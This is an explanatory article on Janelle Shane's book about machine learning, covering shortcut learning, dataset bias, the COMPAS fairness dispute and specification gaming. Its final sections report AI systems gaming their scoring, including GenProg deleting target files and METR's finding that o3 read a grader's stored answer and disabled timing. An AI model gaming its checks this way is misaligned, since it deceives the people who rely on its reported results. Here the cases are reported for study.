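# Janelle Shane's "You Look Like a Thing and I Love You" (2019)

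## From blog experiments to a book about narrow AI, 2016–2019

*You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* is a popular-science book about how machine learning works and why it goes wrong. Janelle Shane, an American optics researcher, wrote it and drew its cartoons. Voracious, a Little, Brown imprint at Hachette Book Group, published it on 5 November 2019, and Headline published it in Britain under its Wildfire imprint. The 2021 paperback has 272 pages.

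Shane earned her doctorate in electrical engineering at UC San Diego and worked on lasers by day, with neural networks as a hobby. According to Scientific American, the hobby began with someone else's list of computer-generated recipes, which called for shredded bourbon and chopped water. She used her own laptop to generate recipes too, and since 2016 she has written about such experiments on her blog, AI Weirdness. The book took her two years, and she nearly named it "Kevin", as she wrote on publication day in *I trained a neural net on my own book*.

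The introduction ends with five principles that Shane drew from the experiments. Chapter 1, "What Is AI?", defines the term, and chapter 2 covers the kinds of task that suit AI. Chapter 3, "How Does It Actually Learn?", explains how neural networks work.

### What Shane means by AI

The book uses "AI" to mean only machine learning. Shane contrasts this with ordinary rules-based programming, in which a programmer writes down every step. To make a rules-based program tell knock-knock jokes, she would work out the formula herself, leave blanks for the name and the punchline, and supply a list of entries for each. The program could only combine the entries she had given it. A machine-learning program is given existing jokes, or some other goal such as a game score, and works out its own rules by trial and error. Her definition includes some old, simple methods, such as Markov chains and random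 forests, but excludes science-fiction robots and the people companies hire to pretend to be AIs.

Most of her experiments use one kind of machine learning, the neural network. This is a program made of many simple units, which she calls cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the total on. Shane explains the arithmetic with a magic hole in the ground that produces random sandwiches, of which one in a thousand is worth eating. The network's job is to rate each sandwich from its ingredients. In the simplest version every ingredient feeds straight into the final score, with a weight of 1 for good ingredients and 0 for bad ones:

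score = (weight of ingredient 1) + (weight of ingredient 2) + …

If a sandwich's score is the sum of its ingredients' scores, peanut butter and marshmallow get 1 + 1 = 2, while mud and eggshells get 0. Chicken and marshmallow also get 2, because adding the scores doesn't account for good ingredients that clash. A hidden layer, which is a row of extra cells between the ingredients and the final score, can fix this. Suppose one of these cells has a threshold of 15 and receives chicken and marshmallow with a weight of 10 each. Either ingredient alone brings the cell to 10, so it outputs nothing. Together they bring it to 20, which switches it on, and its connection to the final score has a weight of −100, so the sandwich loses 2,000 points. The threshold is one kind of activation function. Without an activation function, extra layers would add nothing, since a sum of sums is just another sum.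 Using networks with many hidden layers is called deep learning.

The network learns these weights through training, which starts from random values. In Shane's example, the untrained network gives marshmallow 10, mud 2 and eggshells 0, so it gives a sandwich containing all three 12 points, a score human judges disagree with. One sandwich doesn't show which weight is wrong, but from a batch of ten the training procedure can work out which small changes would have brought the scores closer to the judges' scores. It might lower the weight of mud a little. It then repeats the process with new batches thousands of times.

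No one decides what each cell in a network trained this way will do, and people can seldom work it out afterwards. Shane describes an exception, a network that OpenAI researchers trained to predict the next letter in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its cells turned out to track whether a review was favourable.

### How char-rnn writes

Many of the blog's early experiments used char-rnn, a small neural network that writes text one character at a time. Andrej Karpathy released the code in 2015 with his essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates with every character it reads.

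The program needs a seed character to start writing. The network uses that character and its current state to compute a score for every character in its alphabet, and the program converts the scores into probabilities, P(next character | all the characters so far). It then picks a character at random according to those probabilities, so it usually picks a likely character but sometimes an unlikely one. The network takes the chosen character as its next input and updates its state, and the cycle repeats until the program has written a line or a page.

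Training applies the same process to text that people have already written, where the next character is known. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to that character. If the text so far is "Who's ther" and the network gives "e" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, which raises the probability of the true next character.

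Nothing in this training refers to words, jokes or food, so the most common patterns appear in the output first. In *The Silicon Gourmet*, a post of February 2016, Shane printed samples from successive stages of training on recipes. After a few tens of rounds, the output was scattered letters, but they were mostly lower-case, with plenty of line breaks, as in a recipe. A later version produced ingredient lists that ran on for pages. An even later one wrote a whole recipe, but put the baking step first and called for chopped whipped cream. Training on knock-knock jokes followed a similar progression. At first the output was almost all k's and spaces, then "Whock" over and over, then a correct opening. For a while, a joke about a cow with no lips, whose punchline is a string of o's, dominated the output. Eventually the network produced one working pun of its own, on the name Alec. Shane argues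 that the dataset was far too small for the network to have gained any understanding, and attributes the pun to something closer to monkeys at typewriters.

A network can also achieve a low penalty without producing anything new, since reciting its training text counts as a perfect result. When Shane trained char-rnn on only a few hundred fortune-cookie messages, it went straight from near-gibberish to reciting them word for word, as she recounts in *Fortune cookies written by neural network*. She got original fortunes only by cutting the stretch of text that the network could use to 35 characters, which is shorter than an average fortune.

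### The pickup lines of 2017

For the experiment that gave the book its title, Shane scraped pickup lines from the internet. Gathering them was "much more painful than I had expected", she wrote, because most were obscene, aggressive or insulting. Early in training, the network got the spacing about right but little else, producing strings such as "De'ver dincing you bangting Won pantt ore", which Engadget quoted in *This neural network generates weird and adorable pickup lines* (2017).

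The network learned the sentence forms fairly early. Smithsonian magazine's *This Artificial Neural Network Generates Absurd Pickup Lines* gives two of them, "You must be a … because …" and "Hey baby, wanna …". Vocabulary was harder, and the network reliably used only words that appeared repeatedly in the data, such as sky, heart, love and beautiful. Shane joked that she had probably confused it further by including the Harry Potter and astrophysics lines.

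The network never produced the nastiest pickup lines because most of them depend on wordplay. A pun works because one word has two meanings or sounds like another, and char-rnn had only spelling to learn from. Any particular pun may occur once in the dataset, while the wording around it recurs often. The network therefore reproduced that wording and filled the gap with probable letters: "Are you a candle? Because you're so hot of the looks with you." A real line probably linked "candle" and "hot," but the rest of the sentence makes no sense.

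"You look like a thing and I love you" came out of the same process. Its words are common, its grammar holds, and "thing" appears where a person would have put the compliment. Readers supply the charm themselves. The line also has the advantage of being short, at 36 characters. The same network generated "I have a cenver? Because I just stowe must your worms", and a person had to decide which of the two belonged on a cover.

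### Short memory and narrow tasks

Length matters because char-rnn, as Shane describes it, processes only a few dozen characters at a time. Strictly speaking, the network carries its state forward without limit, but training traces each error back over a chunk of fixed length, so the network is unlikely to learn connections that span more than one chunk. A recipe, unlike a pickup line, is too long to fit in one chunk. In the 2016 experiment the chunk was 65 characters, so the title was out of range by the time the network reached the instructions.

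The generated recipes reproduced patterns that sit close together in real recipes, but not the connections between distant parts of the page. They had the meat browned at the start, the dish covered with plastic wrap before chilling, and the food served at the end. But Shane told Science Friday about recipes that take a pie out of the oven when none ever went in, and that start as cookies and finish as soup. In *How a neural net makes cookies* (2019), she tried textgenrnn, a similar program by Max Woolf with a range of about 40 characters. It repeatedly added sugar because the earlier mentions of sugar were outside that range. Having many examples did not solve the problem. Her first recipe network had about 30,000, and she wrote in 2018 that its recipes were "usually inadvisable and frequently impossible".

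Shane claims that the narrower the task, the smarter an AI seems. A task is narrow in this sense when the program can take in nearly everything that matters to it. A guinea pig's name needs a dozen characters and no facts about the world, and a bad one seems whimsical. A casserole recipe needs a plan and some notion of what an onion is. The same network can therefore look witty when it names guinea pigs and hopeless when it writes recipes. Shane's sandwich sorter shows how much of the narrowing people do beforehand. She sets aside recognising the ingredients and moving the sandwiches, both of which she calls really hard, so the network only has to turn a list of ingredients into one number.

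Developers often start training on new data with the weights of an earlier network instead of random ones. This is called transfer learning, and it saves hours of computing because the network can already form words from letters. A further limit of these networks is that the old material can show up in the new output. *Artificial stupidity*, the *Physics World* review, picked out Shane's ice-cream flavour "Necrostar with Chocolate Person", which came from a network previously trained on the names of heavy-metal bands. In *Ask An Ice Cream Professional*, the ice-cream maker Aaron Cohen proposed making "Silence Cherry", also from the first metal-influenced list, with shredded cherry. The mixture was an accident. Shane wrote that she had mixed up the datasets, and the blogger iconix (2018) reports more exactly that she had trained on the bands first and added the ice cream afterwards.

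When iconix tried the same trick with song titles and the titles of scientific papers, the network seemed to lose the first set immediately and generated only the second. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Both tasks use the same weights, so training on the new task overwrites the values that worked for the old one. The network therefore blends the two only briefly, and Shane learned to stop training at that point. In *Your pumpkin spice experience, brought to you by AI*, she trained a network on the names of 3,584 pumpkin, spice and winter beers, then for a few seconds on metal band names, and got "Dead Pumpkin Storm".

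Some sinister flavours appeared even without band names in the training data. A coding class at Kealing Middle School in Austin, Texas, gave Shane its own list of 1,600 ice-cream flavours, and in 2018 she trained char-rnn on it from scratch. The results included "Death Bean" and "Blood Sundae", which she attributed to blood oranges and a real flavour called Death by Chocolate.

According to New Atlas, Shane argues in the book that practical neural networks of the time mostly did one thing because small networks forget an old task when they learn a new one, and larger networks that retain both tend to be bad at choosing which lesson applies. She based the claim about small networks on her own experiments. Her claim about large networks described the state of the art in 2019, and later, more general models made it out of date.

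### Five principles and a worm

Shane calls what she learned from all this the Five Principles of AI Weirdness. The extract from her introduction in Outlook Business gives them, in paraphrase, as follows:

1. AI is dangerous because it has too little intelligence, and not because it has too much.
2. Its brainpower is roughly a worm's.
3. It has no real grasp of the problem that people want it to solve.
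4. It nevertheless does exactly what its instructions specify, or comes as close as it can.
5. It takes the easiest route to the goal, as when an image recogniser learned to report sheep wherever it found green fields.

Shane writes that the networks she used for much of the book's text have about as many neurons as a worm. With its default settings, char-rnn has two layers of 128 units, and the total of 256 is close to the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the standard laboratory worm. The comparison doesn't cover the number of connections or what an animal does with them. A worm has to feed itself, whereas Shane's network could use all its units to generate recipes.

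The worm comparison was out of date as a statement about AI in general before the book went on sale, as chapter 3 shows. The network that learned from Amazon reviews had about as many neurons as a jellyfish, and the largest networks of the day, which took months and tens of thousands of dollars to train, had more than a honeybee. Shane also cites a leading researcher's 2016 estimate that artificial networks might approach the human neuron count around 2050. She doubts that this would bring human intelligence, since a single human neuron is so complex that it resembles a whole many-layered network. That objection is sound, but it also weakens the worm comparison. If artificial and biological neurons are so different, counting them shows how small her programs were but not much about how clever they were.

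Engineers usually measure the size of language models, networks that predict the next piece of text, in weights. A default char-rnn with an alphabet of 65 characters has roughly 240,000 weights. On the day the book came out, Shane used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to imitate the book. That version had 345 million weights, about 1,400 times as many as the char-rnn. In 2021 she repeated the pickup-line experiment with GPT-3, which was 116 times bigger than GPT-2, according to Stefanie Ullmann's *Can I see your parts list*.

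## How AI learns the wrong lesson from its data

The sheep in Shane's fifth principle come from her test of Microsoft Azure's image labeller, a commercial service that captions and tags photographs. She gave it pictures of empty, treeless green hillsides, and it tagged them "sheep". In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), a blog post reprinted in Nautilus, she wrote that she had zoomed in on one picture and checked every speck, and that the labeller made the same mistake with every landscape of that kind.

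The cause is the training data. Azure's developers used hand-labelled photographs, and sheep in photographs mostly stand on grass. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them with sheep, and a green hillside appears in 95 of the sheep photographs and in 5 of the other 900. A network that answers "sheep" whenever it detects a green hillside is right 990 times out of 1,000. Its score would be hardly any better if it had learned what a sheep looks like, and a hillside is easier to detect because it fills most of the picture. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the designer wanted the network to learn.

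Shane also tried the reverse, using pictures of sheep in unexpected places. She ran most of them through NeuralTalk2, another captioning program. The captions described sheep indoors as cats, sheep or goats in people's arms as dogs, sheep painted orange as flowers, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes.

Azure was notorious for reporting giraffes in pictures that had none, and Shane repeats a rumour that its original dataset had too many of them. She doesn't confirm it, but the explanation is plausible. If giraffes were far more common in the training photographs than in the ones people later submitted, Azure could have learned that "giraffe" was a good guess for an unclear picture and kept guessing it after that stopped being true.

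Shane returned to giraffes in 2023, when a zoo in Tennessee announced the birth of one without spots. She tested two recent models that answer questions about images, MMICL and InstructBLIP, on photographs of it, and both did badly. Their training data probably contained no giraffes without spots, and she suggested that a model trained to give the most likely answer tends to overlook anything unusual.

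### Rulers in the skin-cancer photographs

In 2017 a Stanford team published a study in *Nature* that compared a neural network with dermatologists. *What is AI?* (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020), a review for dermatologists, describes it as the first study of its kind. The team took Google's Inception network, already trained to sort everyday photographs, and trained it further on about 127,000 pictures of skin lesions. More than 20 dermatologists looked at 265 ordinary photographs and 111 taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. For each picture, they decided whether to biopsy or treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient. The network did better than the average dermatologist, and in each of the two categories of lesion only one dermatologist did better than the network.

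The network was also more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler beside it. Dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only when it worries them, so the photographs with rulers showed cancer more often. The *Nature* paper doesn't mention this. The account comes from press coverage of Novoa, the physician who had approached Stanford's computer scientists about the project. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes that coverage in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019) introduced Shane with a stronger version, in which the network learns that tumours "always have a ruler next to them", though a tendency would have been enough for it to learn the association.

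Branwen questions whether the ruler would do any harm in practice, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring the lesions that worry them. That may be right in a clinic, but the ruler is informative only because a dermatologist has already become suspicious of the lesion. Someone who photographs a mole at home has had no such examination, and a network that relies on rulers would be too likely to classify the mole as harmless.

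Testing on new photographs may not expose a shortcut, because developers usually hold back part of their own collection for the test. If rulers tend to appear with cancer in the training photographs, they will in the test photographs too. Du‐Harpur and colleagues therefore give more weight to tests on completely separate data. They cite a skin-lesion network whose developers reported an area under the curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When other researchers tried it on 100 lesions from a different collection, it got 29 right. Rulers may not have been the reason, since a different camera or mix of diseases can also lower accuracy.

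Removing the lesion is a more direct test. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on a system for diagnosing skin conditions, cites work by Bissoto and colleagues, who found that classifiers stayed accurate on photographs with the lesion removed, where the remaining evidence was rulers, ink marks, hair and the borders of the frame. As in Shane's test with the empty hillsides, if the answer doesn't change when the object is gone, the network was relying on something else.

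The *CAMEO* system also had trouble with a ruler in 2026. Its developers used attribution maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer. On HAM10000, a collection of dermatoscope images, the maps kept highlighting a ruler in the upper right corner. This is weaker evidence than the missing lesions, because the mapping method responds strongly to any sharp edge, whether or not the classifier depends on it. The ruler was still a practical problem because the system uses the maps to outline the lesion and then to make new training images, all of which would have included the highlighted ruler. The developers set the program to ignore the part of the picture where the ruler appears.

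### The tank detector

The best-known story about AI shortcuts is probably a legend. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network seems to work perfectly, but then someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so it has only learned to recognise the weather.

Branwen collected versions of the story going back to the early 1990s and found that they contradict one another on almost every detail, including the decade, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud. None leads back to a primary source. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested from the audience that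 the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he didn't say that anyone had checked. Branwen thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford, whose image processing removed differences in overall brightness. If so, their network probably couldn't have made the mistake. Kanal and his colleague published a paper in 1964, but the Army classified the project's final reports, so they couldn't publish later results that might have countered the rumour.

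Another popular example, a network that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, is real but often misreported. The researchers deliberately trained it badly to find out whether people would notice.

In one real case, Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They photographed one box, and therefore one class, at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of what it was using showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

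Branwen concludes that the legend exaggerates the danger. When a network has to sort a million varied photographs into a thousand classes, few shortcuts work across all of them, so training favours features that generalise. Classifiers also tend to get worse on a new dataset without becoming useless. In one 2011 test, which used support vector machines rather than neural networks, accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36%. Branwen's argument is fair for large, general collections, though Azure's labeller was also general and still labelled empty hills as having sheep. The argument is less reassuring for medicine, where a collection may come from a few clinics that each photograph patients in their own way.

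### Class imbalance

Training can go wrong even without a misleading feature if one answer is much more common than the others. Shane illustrates this with her sandwich hole, where only one sandwich in a thousand is good. A network that calls every sandwich bad is 99.9% accurate but never finds a good one. A network that finds the good sandwich but also mistakes five bad ones for good is more useful, yet only 99.5% accurate. If accuracy is the only measure, training will lead to the useless network.

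Class imbalance, in which one kind of example far outnumbers another, affects any search for a rare event. The book's examples include solar flares and medical images in which one cell among hundreds is abnormal. For a network that rates sandwiches, the book's remedy is to filter the training examples so that good and bad sandwiches are about equally common. Always answering "bad" then scores only 50%, so the network has to learn something about sandwiches to do better.

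Balancing the data causes a problem when the network is used on sandwiches from the real hole. If it now judges 90% of good sandwiches and 90% of bad ones correctly, then out of 1,000 sandwiches it will probably find the one good sandwich, but it will also recommend about 100 of the 999 bad ones. Someone still has to correct for how rare good sandwiches are, for example by requiring a higher score before the network recommends a sandwich.

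### Learning from people's decisions

Shane points out that an AI trained to copy people predicts what they would have done, which may differ from what is best. If those people were unfair, accurate predictions of their decisions will be unfair too. Bias is then a shortcut, because a person's sex or race may help predict whom an employer chose in the past even if it has no bearing on how well they would do the job.

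Amazon had this problem with an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had trained it on résumés from the previous ten years, most of which came from men. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to these terms, but they couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't sort applicants by sex in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

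Language models have the same weakness, even though their developers didn't train them on one company's hiring. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington had three such models rank real résumés against job descriptions, changing only the applicants' names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%. Leaving out the name would remove this signal, but Amazon's experience suggests that a résumé contains others.

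### Why the kitchen fills with women

A model's answers can also be more skewed than its training data, which is called bias amplification. The book's example is an AI that labelled pictures of people cooking. It comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied imSitu, a collection of photographs with labels for the activity and for who or what plays each part in it. They kept 212 activities that people perform, about 60,000 images in all. For each activity they computed

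bias towards men = (images with a man) / (images with a man + images with a woman)

first in the training data, and then in a trained model's predictions for images it hadn't seen. For cooking, the figure was 33% in the training data and 16% in the predictions. The paper's abstract puts this differently, as cooking being "over 33% more likely" to involve women, with a rise to 68% after training. Those are gaps in percentage points: 67 minus 33 is roughly 33, and 84 minus 16 is 68. In the training data women were in fact twice as common as men.

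A hypothetical example shows how guessing "woman" can raise accuracy. A model is given 100 cooking pictures, 67 of women and 33 of men. It can identify the person in half of them but not in the rest, perhaps because the face is turned away. If it guesses "woman" for two thirds of the unclear pictures and "man" for the rest, it keeps the proportions of the training data and gets about 56% of those pictures right. If it always guesses "woman", it gets 67% right. But then the only people it labels as men are the men it could identify, about 16 or 17 out of 100. This nearly matches the real figure, but only by coincidence, since the numbers here were chosen for the example and the study didn't measure how many pictures were unclear.

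The effect across all the activities was smaller than in the kitchen. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points and occurred for 45.75% of the activities. It was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities that were already strongly skewed. The share of men among people serving fell from 40% in the training data to 12% in the predictions, while their share among people tuning rose from 88% to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the amplification. Their method adjusts the predictions for the whole test set together until the proportion of men and women for each activity is close to that in the training data. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, although the share of men among the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. The method is designed to raise that share no higher than the 33% in the training data. It does not address whether photographs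 from the web are the right standard for who cooks.

### The dispute over COMPAS

For risk scores in criminal justice, people disagree about what an unbiased result would even be. COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, using a questionnaire among other things. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who reoffended within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these numbers:

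| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 (45%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). It made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, giving low-risk scores to 48% of those who reoffended, compared with 28% of Black defendants who reoffended.

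Northpointe looked at how often defendants with the same rating reoffended. Among those COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could read the rating in much the same way for both groups. The company argued that the unequal error rates followed naturally from applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores.

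Both calculations are correct. They divide the same 805 people by different totals and are easy to confuse. In its published answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of Black "higher risk defendants were misclassified". Its own table shows 37% for that group, and the 45% applies to the Black defendants who didn't reoffend.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error affects Northpointe's calculation, which mixes people who reoffended with people who didn't. It hardly changes ProPublica's error rates, because each is calculated from only one of these groups.

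Better software could not have satisfied both sides completely. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three conditions for risk scores expressed as probabilities. The first is calibration, which means that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 should reoffend. The second is that reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

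The reason takes only a little algebra. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, x the average score of its reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to p·(1 − x + y) = y.

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation has to hold for two values of p, which is possible only if 1 − x + y and y are both zero. Then x is 1 and y is 0, so every reoffender has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. In ProPublica's sample, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and COMPAS was far from perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are made, so it also applies to a judge who estimates the risks unaided.

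This proof does not fully support Northpointe's argument that the unequal errors were unavoidable. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) treats the score and the yes-or-no classification as separate outputs. It shows that calibrated scores can be designed so that a single cutoff for everyone produces equal error rates, and it does this for COMPAS. However, the same classification would then mean different things for the two groups. If both groups had the error rates that ProPublica found for all defendants together, about 67% of the Black defendants in the higher-risk category would reoffend, compared with only 56% of the white defendants.

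All these calculations treat a new arrest as proof of reoffending. Shane describes how an algorithm that predicts crime from arrest records can lead the police to send more officers to the neighbourhoods with the most arrests. Those officers then see more crime and make more arrests, which raises the next prediction even if these neighbourhoods have no more crime than others. If the police in Broward County were more likely to arrest a Black offender than a white one for the same offence, the 51% and the 39% would partly measure policing. Neither side's test could detect this, because both check the scores against the same arrests.

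## Reward hacking and the contrast with science-fiction AI

An image labeller learns from photographs that come with the right answers, but many tasks have no such answers to copy. For example, nobody can write down the correct joint movements for a robot whose body the computer has yet to design. The programmer instead writes a reward function, a rule that scores every attempt, and the system searches for whatever raises the score. When a system gets a high score in a way the programmer didn't intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

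Many of Shane's examples come from evolutionary algorithms. Such a program starts with a population of random candidates, for instance simulated robots with different bodies and controllers. It runs and scores each one, replaces the low scorers with slightly altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats the cycle for many generations. Only the scores decide which candidates survive, so the procedure doesn't favour a robot that walks over one that gets the same score some other way.

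In an example with invented numbers, a programmer wants a robot that walks, and scores each candidate by the distance from the starting line to its farthest part after ten seconds. One candidate has clumsy legs and manages one metre. Another is a rigid tower, two metres tall, that tips over at the start. Its top lands two metres away, so it gets twice the walker's score and leaves more descendants. A mutation that makes the tower 20 centimetres taller adds 20 centimetres to its score. A better walker needs legs, joints and timing that work together, and a change to one of them may add nothing. The walkers die out, although their descendants might eventually have covered ten metres.

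Karl Sims ran into this problem in his 1994 work on virtual creatures made of blocks. He scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would develop limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims had to let each creature finish falling before measuring its speed. Shane built a falling tower herself at a workshop in Vancouver in April 2019, using craft materials and four weak motors. She wrote on AI Weirdness (2019) that the tower missed the finish line, a metre away, by an inch.

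### Three examples and their source

Shane had collected cases like this in an April 2018 post on AI Weirdness. She credits *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018). Its organisers used the field's mailing lists to ask for anecdotes, chose 32 from 90 submissions, and made the contributors co-authors. The stories are therefore much better sourced than the one about the tank detector, but Shane's retelling sometimes differs from the paper in its details.

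In one example, Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump as high as possible. His first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. (Shane's post describes it as the height of the tallest block.) This produced jumpers about 15 centimetres tall that got about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it also produced a tall tower that stood still, because a tall body's centre of gravity is high before it moves and the score didn't subtract that starting height.

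For his second attempt, Krcah scored each creature on how high it raised the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing. The results improved nearly tenfold, and some of the creatures were again extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot into the air as it went over. Krcah wanted the whole body to leave the ground, but the score measured the height of only one block, and a longer pole carried that block higher.

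In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would stop aircraft quickly and safely on the deck of a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the braking pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The software was braking so hard that the force became too large a number for the simulator to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. A 16-digit binary counter, for example, can count up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to 0. The simulator therefore recorded the enormous force as zero and gave a perfect score to a landing that, as Shane points out, would have killed the pilot. Feldt had chosen a sensible thing to measure, but the simulator stored the wrong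 value for it.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a buggy sorting program to GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that fixes other people's code, and scored each candidate repair by how many tests it passed. The researchers wanted all the original numbers, sorted, but the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A further test comparing the contents of the output with those of the input would have prevented this, though a human programmer would hardly have needed one. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched a set of target files, and one candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave that candidate and all the others perfect scores.

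The book devotes a chapter to simulated robots that learn to walk. According to *Physics World*, a robot forbidden to fall over may spin along awkwardly or exploit flaws in the simulated physics, and Shane compares the results to games played by "very literal-minded toddlers". She also describes a system driven by curiosity instead of a specific goal. It predicts what will happen next and earns a reward when it is wrong, which pushes it towards situations it can't yet predict. But random static on a television is never predictable, so the system can collect rewards indefinitely by watching it. Shane writes that one remedy is to reward the system for learning as well as for making wrong predictions.

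### Literal obedience instead of rebellion

Shane's 2019 TED talk, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, centres on the contrast between real AI and AI in films. In films, AI goes wrong because it stops obeying people and adopts its own goals. Shane said real AI isn't nearly smart enough for that, since it has about the computing power of an earthworm or at most a honeybee. The danger, she said, is that "it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do". Her most serious example was the software that recommends content on Facebook and YouTube. Its developers optimised it for clicks and views, and it got them partly by recommending conspiracy theories and bigotry, with no concept of what the content was or what it might lead to.

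She ended her 2018 post with a related argument. Machine learning takes the easiest route to a solution, she wrote, and killing all humans is really hard, so a system will bake a delicious cake instead if that also solves the problem.

Shane likens worry about an AI takeover to worry about overcrowding on Mars. The comparison goes back to Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, who made it in an interview with the news site Fusion, *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub listed on 27 February 2015. Ng said that overpopulation on Mars might become a serious problem in hundreds of years but that working on it today isn't productive, and that he felt the same about AI turning evil. By that December, a post on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, called the remark famous and reported that Ng had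 changed the example from Mars to Alpha Centauri. He used Mars again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, which Fortune (2016) covered.

Ng allowed that evil AI might come eventually but thought it too distant to study usefully. Reward hacking is not evidence for or against his view of the timing, because a system can meet its stated goal in an unintended way however far off a takeover might be.

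Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher and apparently the author of the Alpha Centauri post, published her own list of such cases in 2018. She calls the behaviour specification gaming. That November, Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* cited examples from her list, including Sims's falling creatures and the skin-cancer network with its rulers, so she and Shane drew on much the same material.

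Safety researchers draw a different lesson from the falling tower. They think the search worked well but optimized the wrong score, and that a stronger search may do worse. Suppose the best intended solution to a problem scores 90, and the best loophole scores 100 but is harder to find. A weak search stops at 90, with a solution the programmer wanted. A stronger search finds the loophole, so the better algorithm produces a worse result with the same reward function.

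Some of Shane's examples fit this account. An algorithm playing the old Atari game *Q\*bert* found a series of moves that triggered a previously unknown bug and greatly increased its score, which does not suggest a weak search. Fraudsters usually understand what the rules are for, and Shane writes that many kinds of crime and fraud could count as reward hacking.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "smart", which can mean knowing what people want or being good at raising a score. Krcah's creatures knew nothing about people, but the algorithm that bred them was good at raising scores. If ignorance causes reward hacking, the problem should fade as systems learn what people want. But if it comes from searching hard for high scores, that knowledge won't help unless training also gets the system to act on it.

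### What language models do when they know better

Researchers can test this with language models, because they can ask a model what a user wants. Developers now train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to a high score more likely.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave programming and research tasks to OpenAI's model o3 and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring program had already worked out the correct answer, and o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, which made it seem almost infinitely fast. METR found reward hacking in only 0.7% of runs on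 one large set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could see the whole scoring function. On one task in that second set, o3 eventually did it in every run.

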